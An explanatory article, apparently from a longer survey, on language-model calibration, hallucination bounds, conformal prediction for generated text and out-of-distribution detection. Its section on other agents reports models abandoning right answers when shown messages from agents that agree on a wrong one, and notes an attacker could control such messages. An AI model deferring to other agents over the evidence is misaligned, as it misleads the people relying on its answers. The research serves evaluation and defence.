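The argument has three steps, and only one has a complete proof. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's semantic confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when its loss cannot be lowered by changing the probability of the top class by an amount that depends only on the confidence. The theorem holds for any model, any collapsing function and any distribution of questions and reference answers. They also prove a version for approximate calibration.

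They then assume that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption.

It remains to be shown that a model that writes one token at a time can easily learn these adjustments. To make Paris-type answers rarer, the model has to change the probabilities of its first token, perhaps long before the word "Paris" appears. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make this change if it receives, at each step, the probability that the text so far will end in the top class. They do not prove that training finds such a circuit.

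The overall claim is therefore a conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed over the classes. That prediction doesn't require identifying the correct class. The conjecture covers only the top answer, because calibrating the probabilities of all classes at once would involve too many possible adjustments for a model to learn.

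To test it, they ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions were mathematics problems from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2 and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a written chain of thought. Each model answered each question 50 times. For short answers and chains of thought in mathematics, they used simple text rules to extract the final result. For the factual questions, another language model grouped the answers by meaning.

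Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. This held even for models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. In mathematics, chain-of-thought reasoning worsened the calibration of both base and instruction-tuned models.

These language models are well calibrated, whereas the image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to training practices. Developers of language models monitor the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers monitor the error rate and often keep training even as the held-out loss rises.

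### What reinforcement learning and reasoning change

The proof relies on log loss, and reinforcement learning optimizes something else. Suppose that, as far as a model can tell, Paris has a 70% chance of being right, Rome 20% and Berlin 10%. If it gives these answers with probabilities a, b and c, its expected reward is

0.7a + 0.2b + 0.1c

This is largest when a = 1, so the best policy is to answer Paris every time, with a semantic confidence of 1. Log loss is smallest when a, b and c are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

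Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated than a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The theory gives no reason to expect a model trained on such pairs to be calibrated, but it doesn't rule it out.

Chain-of-thought reasoning breaks a different step of the argument. Models use it to reach answers they could not have given immediately, so they can't predict at the first token which answer they will reach. This made base models underconfident. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. If 60% of the chains reach the right number and the rest scatter over wrong ones, the semantic confidence is 0.6, while the accuracy of the most common answer is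 close to 100%. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems.

To test this explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. Models tended to be well calibrated when the add-on learned to do this well, though this is a correlation over 15 combinations of model and answer style on one dataset. The add-ons learned badly when the models used chains of thought.

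### Entropy, stated confidence and agreement

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues popularized in 2024, uses the same grouped samples but measures how scattered they are:

H = −Σ π(k | x) · ln π(k | x), summed over the classes k

If seven answers are Paris, two are Rome and one is Berlin, the entropy H is 0.80. If the other three were all Rome, H would be 0.61, while the semantic confidence would still be 0.7. Entropy therefore also reflects how the answers outside the top class are distributed, and it can rank answers from most to least doubtful. But an entropy of 0.80 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of right answers, so it has to be converted into a probability before its calibration can be assessed.

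Asking the model how sure it is takes less computation. This verbalized confidence needs only one answer, and users can read it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that it is sensitive to the prompt's wording. It also conflates whether the model has usable information about its own uncertainty with whether it expresses that information accurately. A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

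*A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement among samples in five commercial models. Its measure, Sem-ECE, is the ordinary ECE with semantic confidence in place of a classifier's confidence.

Wang and colleagues' main refinement addresses a bias that comes from using the same samples to choose the most common answer and to measure its share. Suppose a model is evenly split between two answers and is sampled twice. Half the time the samples agree, which suggests a confidence of 1, and half the time they differ, which suggests 0.5. The average is 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. They therefore also tried choosing the answer with one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. This underestimates confidence, because the most common answer in the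 first half sometimes isn't the model's most likely one. Both errors vanish as the number of samples grows.

With 50 samples per question, the split version never had a higher ECE than the simple one. It also beat stated confidence in 12 of 15 cases:

| Model | SimpleQA: stated | SimpleQA: sampled | Humanity's Last Exam: stated | Humanity's Last Exam: sampled | PopQA: stated | PopQA: sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
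| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% | 17.9% | 68.0% | 45.2% | 37.6% | 26.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.3% | 34.5% | 45.6% | 44.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37.7% | 17.2% | 79.2% | 52.3% | 45.9% | 30.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.6% | 34.9% | 73.2% | 58.4% | 43.1% | 30.2% |
| Mistral Large | 60.2% | 51.2% | 81.4% | 67.5% | 47.2% | 47.4% |

The figures are ECEs, so lower is better, and "sampled" is the split version. Wang and colleagues counted answers without a readable confidence score as 100% confident, which may have raised the ECE for stated confidence.

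Even the better figures are poor. Sampling measures how often a model's answers agree, and they can agree on something false. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, but its average semantic confidence by the simple count was 84%. When asked for a number, it stated a lower confidence, which was closer to its actual accuracy. All five are commercial models of the kind that gets further training after pretraining, and Nakkiran and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect such models to be calibrated.

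### Training for calibration

Temperature scaling, when used to repair a tuned model's calibration, can make it worse if the kind of question changes. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that applying a temperature fitted in one domain to multiple-choice questions in another raised a Llama 3.1 model's ECE from 17.8% to 25.1%.

Their alternative changes the model itself through bilevel optimization, which solves two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary training with log loss, except that every token in the vocabulary gets its own temperature and offset. The outer problem is to choose these temperatures and offsets to maximize the entropy of the model's predictions on held-out questions, which counteracts overconfidence. The inner problem keeps the model from becoming merely vague.

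Jin and colleagues used a bilevel method to train four tuned models on PopQA, then tested them on TriviaQA with free-text answers. The average Sem-ECE was 6.7%, compared with 8.5% for the untreated models. The method had the lowest error on only two of the four, cutting it from 7.4% to 3.7% for Mistral-7B and slightly, from 5.1% to 4.9%, for Llama 3.1. OLMo-2-7B was marginally better calibrated without it. On Vicuna-7B, the method gave 11.1%, while adding a simple reward for entropy to the training loss gave 7.6%.

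The method assumes that the problem is overconfidence. There is no reason to expect it to help a model that is already underconfident, as base models were when they reasoned about mathematics. More entropy could make such a model worse.

### When many answers are acceptable

So far each question has had one right answer. If someone asks for a random city, many answers are right, so a semantic confidence of 0.01 in Lima doesn't suggest that Lima is wrong. Calibration here means that the model's outputs follow an intended distribution. Entropy calibration also compares a model with a target distribution, the distribution of human text, but it compares only one average.

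Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. One of their two methods calculates the correct probability for every token. Suppose the task is to pick a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and every digit is a token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.2, because both 1 and 10 start with it, and each digit from 2 to 9 should have probability 0.1. After a 1, the model should write 0 half the time and stop half the time. In the other method, the model trains on many random draws and has to infer these probabilities from them.

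Both methods reduced the distance between the models' samples and the target, typically by a factor of two to four, even for families of distributions absent from training. Some of the improvement carried over to ordinary language. When asked for a random name, food or landmark, Qwen3-14B gave distinct answers in 11% of its samples before training and in 49% after training on exact token probabilities. Variety increased in eight of the 12 models and fell in three, while arithmetic reasoning generally got worse.

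A model with this skill may still be overconfident about facts, because Baldelli and colleagues did not train or test its confidence in its answers. The training also doesn't remove the need for a known target distribution. The prompt specifies one for numbers, but nobody has decided whether a request for "a random city" should make Lima and a village of 300 people equally likely.

### Must a calibrated model hallucinate?

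Matching a distribution can conflict with telling the truth. Kalai and Vempala prove this for "arbitrary" facts, which no rule can predict, such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. They deliberately choose favorable assumptions: the training texts are independent draws from one distribution, they contain no errors, each states at most one such fact, and the language model writes without a prompt. The language model is calibrated if the statements it makes with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in natural text.

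Suppose that 20% of the facts in the training texts appear there exactly once. By a classic estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about 20% of the facts in future texts will then be ones that the training texts do not contain. A calibrated model has to reserve about 20% of its probability for statements it has never seen. It can't tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99% over the n training texts,

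hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

A model that only repeats its training texts never hallucinates. But it assigns a total probability of 100% to facts it has seen, although they will make up only 80% of future facts. Its miscalibration is therefore 20%, and the lower bound on its hallucination rate drops to zero.

The bound also depends on a regularity assumption, that no single unseen fact is much more probable than the others. The bound doesn't cover anything that follows from rules, such as arithmetic. It also doesn't explain invented references to articles, since most real articles appear in many places. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, studied the bound in a controlled setting and note that its last two terms are negligible for realistic amounts of data. This leaves a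 trade-off between the share of facts seen once and miscalibration. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise applies the theory only to facts that a model must learn through repetition, such as the year a novel came out.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to prompts, to answers like "I don't know" and to errors of any kind. They do it by turning the language model back into a classifier that answers one question: is this output valid? Let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible errors. The classifier calls an output valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Its test consists half of valid texts from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. Without prompts, the result is

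error rate of the language model ≥ 2 · (error rate of the classifier) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the language model assigns to outputs above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

Twice the classifier's error rate is the share of errors it accepts plus the share of valid text it rejects. The classifier accepts only outputs to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors it accepts is at most the model's total probability of producing those errors. The share of valid text it rejects is at most δ more than the model's probability of producing any rejected output. That probability includes the rejected errors and at most |V|/|E| from rejected valid outputs. Adding these bounds shows that twice the classifier's error rate is at most the model's total probability of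 error plus |V|/|E| and δ.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error rate must be at least 19.5% minus δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small in base models for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues expect semantic calibration. If δ were large, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the log loss, and training should already have made that improvement.

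Kalai and colleagues argue that, despite results like these, hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. It has a large δ because it doesn't imitate the distribution of text, but it can still be well calibrated as measured by ECE, since it can be right every time it commits to an answer.

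Calibrated confidence can even help catch the errors that the theorem predicts. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday and picks dates at random, each answer is almost certainly wrong. Across 50 samples, its answers will scatter over the year, so its semantic confidence will be very low, matching its low accuracy.

Tuned models could use such a signal to decide when not to answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is right with probability c can then expect c − 9(1 − c) points from answering, which is positive only if c is above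 0.9.

### Who decides what counts as the same answer?

All the repairs for questions with one right answer need someone to judge meaning or correctness, and the results depend on those judgments. Suppose ten answers to a question about a battle all give the year 1643, but only four agree on the day. The semantic confidence is 1 if the collapsing function compares years and 0.4 if it compares full dates. A model may be calibrated for one function but not the other. Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem applies to any collapsing function, so it gives no reason to choose one over another.

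In practice, a language model often groups the answers, and it must treat "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" as the same. Confidence comes out higher if the model merges answers too readily and lower if it is too strict. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the judge was GPT-5.4, which was also one of the five models being tested.

Long answers are harder still, because ten biographies of the same person will almost never agree in every detail. A strict collapsing function therefore puts each in its own class, with a confidence of 0.1. Kalai and colleagues can fit such answers into their theory by counting any text with at least one falsehood as an error, though they add that degrees of error would be more natural. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) breaks answers into small factual claims and checks each one against a reliable source. Scored this way, a biography with one false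 claim out of 20 is 95% right, though it counts as an error under the first definition. In about 150,000 answers from 14 models, up to 86% of the claims were false in some domains, even for the best models.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense conclude that calibration for open-ended text has no agreed definition yet. None of the public reports they checked for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, reported calibration, even on tasks where the standard measures work.

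Scoring claims one by one, which methods that filter claims with a guarantee also rely on, doesn't give a confidence for the whole text. Suppose a biography contains 20 claims, each with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.95. The chance that the whole text is free of errors can be anywhere between zero and 95%, depending on how often the errors occur together, as with the steps of a long task.

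## Do conformal guarantees hold for generated text?

Calibration shows how often a model is right, while conformal prediction lets the user choose that rate. The user sets an error rate, such as 10%, and the method replaces the classifier's single best label with a set of labels, such as "dog or fox", that contains the true one at least 90% of the time. The classifier doesn't have to be calibrated or accurate, although a less accurate one produces larger sets.

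### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs n labelled examples that played no part in training, known as the calibration set. Each example gets a score, usually one minus the probability that the model gives to the true label, so a high score means that the model found the truth unlikely. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest. For an error rate α, the threshold q is the score at position

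⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most q. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set for a new photograph contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

To see why this works, add the new example's true score to the other 99. If the 100 examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is among the lowest 90 with a probability of 90%, and in exactly those cases the set contains the true label. In general, if there are no ties,

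1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the true label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The n + 1 in the position counts the new example along with the calibration examples. With only eight calibration examples and α = 0.1, the formula gives position nine, but there are only eight scores, so the set has to contain every label.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than i.i.d., because independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable. It still fails if the new questions are harder than the old ones, because the new scores then tend to rank near the top.

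The coverage is marginal, meaning it is an average over inputs. If 80% of questions are easy and 20% are hard, a method that covers all the easy ones and half of the hard ones has 90% coverage. A user who asks only hard questions gets 50% coverage.

### Sets of tokens

Building a prediction set means checking every possible label against the threshold. This is quick for a thousand labels but impossible for about 10^470 texts. A complete list would also be of little use, because it would contain every rewording of every acceptable answer.

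Single tokens do come from a fixed list. Deutschmann, Alberts and Rodríguez Martínez (2023), in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, apply conformal prediction within beam search, a procedure that keeps several partial texts and extends them token by token. At each step, a threshold decides which continuations stay. It comes from the calibration texts that passed all earlier thresholds, so each step loses at most a share α of what is left. After L steps,

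P(the reference text is still among the candidates) ≥ (1 − α)^L

For α = 0.05, (1 − α)^L is 0.36 when L = 20 tokens and 0.006 when L = 100. As with the chain rule, the steps don't have to be independent. To guarantee 90% coverage over 20 tokens, α would have to be about 0.5% at each step, which makes the prediction sets larger.

*COVER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the exponential decay by choosing the thresholds for all steps together, so that coverage of the whole sequence approaches at least 1 − α as the calibration set grows. But the target is still one particular wording, and *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) points out that token coverage cannot be converted into a guarantee that a text is correct.

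### One data point per answer

A better fix is to treat the prompt and the complete answer as one data point with one score. If the prompts are exchangeable and the same model answers all of them under the same settings, the scores are exchangeable too, even if the tokens within an answer depend strongly on each other. The drawback is that a 500-token answer provides only one data point.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, use this for chains of thought. A separate program gives each step a risk score, and the method keeps all steps before the first one whose risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the highest one for which

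(1 + number of calibration chains with an error in the kept part) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 annotated chains and α = 0.05, up to four may have an error in their kept part. The kept part of a new chain then has at most a 5% chance of containing an error.

In one example, a boy loses eight water cards from his collection and buys 14 grass cards, and the model has to find the share of water cards. Its first two steps are right, but the third doesn't subtract the lost cards from the total. That step's risk score of 0.473 exceeds the threshold of 0.156, so the method keeps only the first two steps. A second attempt that starts from those two steps gets the right answer. The method works on finished chains of reasoning, and judging a text while the model is still writing it is a separate problem.

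### Sampling until an answer is acceptable

A prediction set can also consist of whole answers if they can be found without searching all possible texts. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) sample answers from the model one at a time. They drop an answer if the model gave it too low a probability or if it is too similar to an earlier one, and they stop once a confidence score for the whole set is high enough. To choose the thresholds for probability, similarity and confidence, they need a judge, a rule or model that labels a text acceptable or not.

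If each sample were acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others, simple arithmetic would be enough. With p = 0.3, seven samples all fail with a probability of 0.7⁷, or about 8%. In reality p is unknown and varies between prompts, so Quach and colleagues test many combinations of thresholds on calibration prompts. A combination passes if it fails so rarely that a true failure rate above ε is implausible. With 100 prompts, ε = 0.1 and a 5% risk of approving a bad combination, a single combination may fail on at most four prompts. Testing several requires a further correction. The resulting guarantee has two layers:

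P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration data) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of calibration sets lead to thresholds that work for at least 90% of new prompts. This guarantee is stronger than the ordinary marginal one, which also averages over calibration sets, but it assumes i.i.d. prompts, not just exchangeable ones.

The method kept its average failure rate within the target for chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions. However, the summaries were judged only by how much their wording overlapped with a human summary, so an "acceptable" summary could contain a false statement. The guarantee also doesn't identify which answer in the set is the acceptable one, which a doctor given several X-ray reports would need to know.

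A prediction set built by sampling can't include a correct answer if the model never generates one. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini solved about 85% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, within 25 attempts, so no choice of thresholds can reach 90% coverage with those attempts. On the same problems, Quach and colleagues' method gave no answers for error rates below about 20%.

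Shahrokhi and colleagues instead predict how many samples each prompt needs, and abstain on prompts that need too many. Their method can meet stricter targets, but this is partly because they count an abstention as the set of all possible texts, which always contains a right answer.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Mohri and Hashimoto treat a vague statement as a prediction set, so they don't need to list answers. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers every more specific statement that implies it, including the one that names the farm. Deleting details from an answer therefore has the same effect as adding labels to a set.

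Their method splits a long answer into claims, scores each claim, deletes those below a threshold and merges the rest. For the calibration answers, a person marks each claim as right or wrong. Each answer then has a lowest safe threshold, at or above which no wrong claim survives. If its wrong claims score 0.2 and 0.6, for example, the safe threshold is just above 0.6. The threshold for new answers is the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among the n safe thresholds, and the guarantee is

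P(every remaining claim follows from the reference) ≥ 1 − α

The conformal guarantee applies to the filtered text as a whole, so unlike a separate confidence for each claim, it doesn't depend on whether errors tend to occur together.

Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim by counting how often it recurred in five other answers to the same question, much as semantic confidence counts whole answers. Before filtering, about 25% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and removed around half of the claims. On real search queries, removing about a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points. Each dataset had only 50 prompts, and half of them were used for calibration, so the share of correct answers varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about nine points.

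*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) notes that this criterion judges every claim separately. This is a weakness for reasoning, because the filter can keep a true line of a proof but delete the line that justified it. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) calibrates the distribution from which the model samples answers, instead of filtering finished answers.

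### Declining to answer

A system can also reply "I don't know" whenever its confidence is below a threshold, as in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024). *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) restates its guarantee, which in words is

P(the model answers and is wrong) ≤ α

If a guarantee limits wrong answers to a fraction α = 0.1 of all questions, answered or not, a model can meet it by answering 20% of the questions and getting half of those wrong. Anyone who receives an answer then faces a 50% risk of error.

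Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, therefore bound the chance that an answer is right, given that the model answers. Let a be the share of questions it is set to answer, b the guaranteed share of its right answers that pass the threshold, and c the number of the n calibration questions that it gets right. Then

P(right | the model answers) ≥ b / (a + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n

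If a model is right on 60% of all questions, and the threshold lets through half of all answers but 75% of the right ones, about 90% of the answers let through are right (0.75 · 0.6 / 0.5). The formula uses the measured accuracy c/n in place of the true accuracy, so the bound is only approximate for small calibration sets. On six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers the model gave were right.

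### Distractors and empty answers

All these guarantees require calibration data that resemble the answers the model gives in use. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this requirement for claim filtering in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a system adds reference documents to the prompt. They assumed perfect retrieval, so the documents always contained enough information to answer.

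In one experiment, a share of the true claims in the models' answers was replaced with plausible false ones (distractors). As that share grew to as much as half, the proportion of filtered answers with no false claims fell sharply below the target. Because the distractors were in the answers and not in the documents, the experiment shows how well the filter catches false claims but not how a model reacts to misleading sources.

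The guarantee could also fail when the threshold was calibrated on a different model's answers. Chen and colleagues set the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated GPT-4 answers and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B. Factuality could then fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics.

Calibrating on answers that also contain distractors brought factuality back up to the target, provided that the calibration set had at least as large a share of them as the test set. The test set's share isn't known in advance. The stricter threshold also left many more answers empty. An empty answer counts as fully factual because it contains no false claims, so a filter can meet any target by deleting everything. Even without distractors, filtering to strict targets removed much of the true content with every scoring method Chen and colleagues used.

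### When other agents are wrong

A conformal guarantee can fail even when the distribution of questions stays the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions that each model answered alone. They then showed the models messages in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer, and coverage fell from 90% to 74%. When the other agents disagreed or all gave the right answer, coverage rose to about 94%.

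Multiple-choice questions have a fixed label set, so the failure must have another cause. Hu and Su illustrate the failure with a threshold that keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.42. The model alone gives the right option a probability of 0.55. After it reads the messages, the right option falls to 0.25 and a wrong option rises to 0.70, so the prediction set contains only the wrong answer.

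Coverage fell more for some questions than it did on average. Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor and looked at questions where its confidence in the right answer had been just high enough for coverage. With the messages, coverage of this group fell from 87% to 47%, while overall coverage was still 76%. Conformal prediction does not guarantee coverage for any particular group, but this group was within three points of the 90% target without the messages.

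Some systems act on their own if the set contains one option and otherwise ask a person. Hu and Su found that when the messages changed Qwen2.5-32B's top answer from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer in 71% of cases. Such a system would have acted on those answers without asking. With a separate threshold for each model, overall coverage was still 90% for Gemma-2-9B but 61% for Qwen2.5-7B.

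A model's own earlier mistakes might have a similar effect, so a threshold from fresh questions may not be valid later in a conversation.

### What reweighting can repair

The standard remedy for changed inputs is weighted conformal prediction. It gives each calibration example x the weight

w(x) = (probability of x in use) / (probability of x in the calibration data)

and computes the threshold from the weighted scores. Suppose that 80 of 100 calibration questions are easy and 20 are hard, but users ask equally many of both. Easy questions then get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This restores the coverage as long as the scores of easy questions, and those of hard ones, are distributed as before. There is a loss of precision, because the weighted examples are worth only

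(Σw)² / Σw² = 100² / 156.25 = 64

ordinary ones.

In Hu and Su's experiment, the questions are the same in both settings, so every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't move, even though the model gives the same question a different score. Defining the input as the question plus the other agents' messages wouldn't fix this, because the calibration data contain no such messages and no weight can make up for missing examples. An attacker who controls the messages can also change them after the defender has estimated the weights. Weights based on prompts wouldn't help against Chen and colleagues' distractors either, since those change the answers but not the prompts.

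Calibrating with the wrong messages present restored 90% coverage by enlarging the prediction sets from an average of 2.4 of the four options to 3.1, but it requires knowing in advance which questions will come with wrong messages. A system that acts only on single-option sets would then act on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models were calibrated and tested alone.

Reweighting is better suited to a change of subject. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, because they can't estimate the probability of a prompt directly. They then train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones and turn its output into weights. This requires a batch of prompts from the new subject, but not their correct answers.

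Lin and colleagues calibrated 16 models on one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With ordinary conformal prediction, every model fell well below 90% coverage on some pairs. Reweighting raised the median coverage of every model and made the prediction sets modestly larger. With reweighting, the guaranteed coverage is 1 − α minus a penalty that depends on how much the scores of the weighted calibration questions still differ from those of the new questions. Measuring this penalty requires correct answers from the new subject. The researchers tested only multiple-choice questions, and they expect that free text will need new score functions.

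## How can unfamiliar inputs be detected without a fixed set of classes?

Reweighting a conformal threshold requires a batch of prompts from the new subject. A system that serves one user at a time has to decide whether each prompt is unfamiliar from that prompt alone, so that it can decline to answer or ask a person. The simplest detector for image classifiers flags an input when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low.

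A language model computes a softmax for every token, but low probabilities there often aren't a sign of unfamiliar input. There may just be many good ways to continue, as when a user asks for a random city.

This problem should be smaller where the prompt leaves less choice of wording, and *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. The paper tested whether the perplexity of a model's own output can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC was 72% for English-to-French translation, where the source sentence largely determines the output, and 64% for news summaries, which can take many equally good forms. The two tests used different models and different unfamiliar data, so freedom of wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

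### Unfamiliar compared with what?

OOD detection also needs a defined distribution to compare inputs against. For a classifier of handwritten digits, any input that isn't a digit is out of distribution. Shaheen and Mendelson note that the boundary is blurry for a model trained on much of the web. Hofmann and colleagues add that training data are often proprietary, and that training has several phases, so it isn't clear which phase's data should define the distribution.

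Researchers therefore pick a narrower distribution p and call an input x out-of-distribution if

p(x) < ε

for some small threshold ε. They may take p from a task, such as summarizing BBC articles, from the domain of a deployment, such as a bank's customer service, or from a collection of requests that someone has vetted. A recipe for lentil soup is out-of-distribution for the bank but not for a collection of harmless requests. The general-purpose model behind the bank's assistant has probably read thousands of recipes, so a flag is no evidence that it would handle this one badly.

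### The likelihood paradox

Training a generative model on examples from p and flagging inputs to which it gives a low likelihood can fail badly, because the model may give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than new examples from p. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that generates images, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so by these averages the model gave a house number about 2^3,300 times the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers. The original failure also appeared in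 a model that generates images pixel by pixel, much as a language model writes token by token.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this happens particularly when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. A biased coin helps explain why. Suppose it lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 3.5 billion (9¹⁰) times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads. Yet 100 heads come up only once in about 38,000 tries, because there is only one such sequence and a vast number with about 90 heads. Anyone who saw 100 heads should suspect a different coin, but a detector that flags low likelihoods would rate this sequence as the most familiar.

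*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes that familiar inputs lie in the model's typical set, where most of its samples fall, and not necessarily where the likelihood is highest. For example, 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time usually give about 90 heads, even though the single most likely sequence is all heads. The proposed test compares an input's likelihood with the range of likelihoods for familiar data, so it can flag an input whose likelihood is too high. It caught the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases.

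Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead correct for whatever makes an input easy to predict in general. They trained a model on the DNA of ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists discovered later. The AUROC was only 62.6%, because the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C. They then trained a background model on the same sequences with some letters changed at random, which destroys most of the patterns peculiar to a class. The score is the log-likelihood ratio

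LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model. If both models predict the general statistics equally well, these cancel. The AUROC rose to 75.5%. For a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, it rose from 8.9% to 99.4%. The method isn't entirely free of assumptions about unfamiliar data, since the researchers tuned the amount of noise on other unfamiliar examples.

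Averaging a text's log-likelihood over its tokens, as perplexity does, removes the penalty on long texts but not the paradox, which arose with images that were all the same size.

### Distances instead of probabilities

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether perplexity could detect unfamiliar inputs to a model trained to summarize BBC articles. Articles from CNN and the Daily Mail usually led to lower perplexity than BBC articles did, so its AUROC for detecting them was 42%, worse than guessing. The model often failed by summarizing a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that can be probable at every token but useless as a summary.

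Their alternative uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a network represents tokens internally. They average the embeddings of all tokens in a text to get one vector z. Then they fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with center μ and covariance Σ, to the vectors of familiar texts, and compute the Mahalanobis distance

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The distance accounts for how much familiar texts vary in each direction. A deviation of 10 adds 100 to the distance in a direction where their standard deviation is 1, but adds only 1 where it is 10. The relative distance subtracts the distance to a background Gaussian based on general web text, much as the likelihood ratio subtracts a background likelihood.

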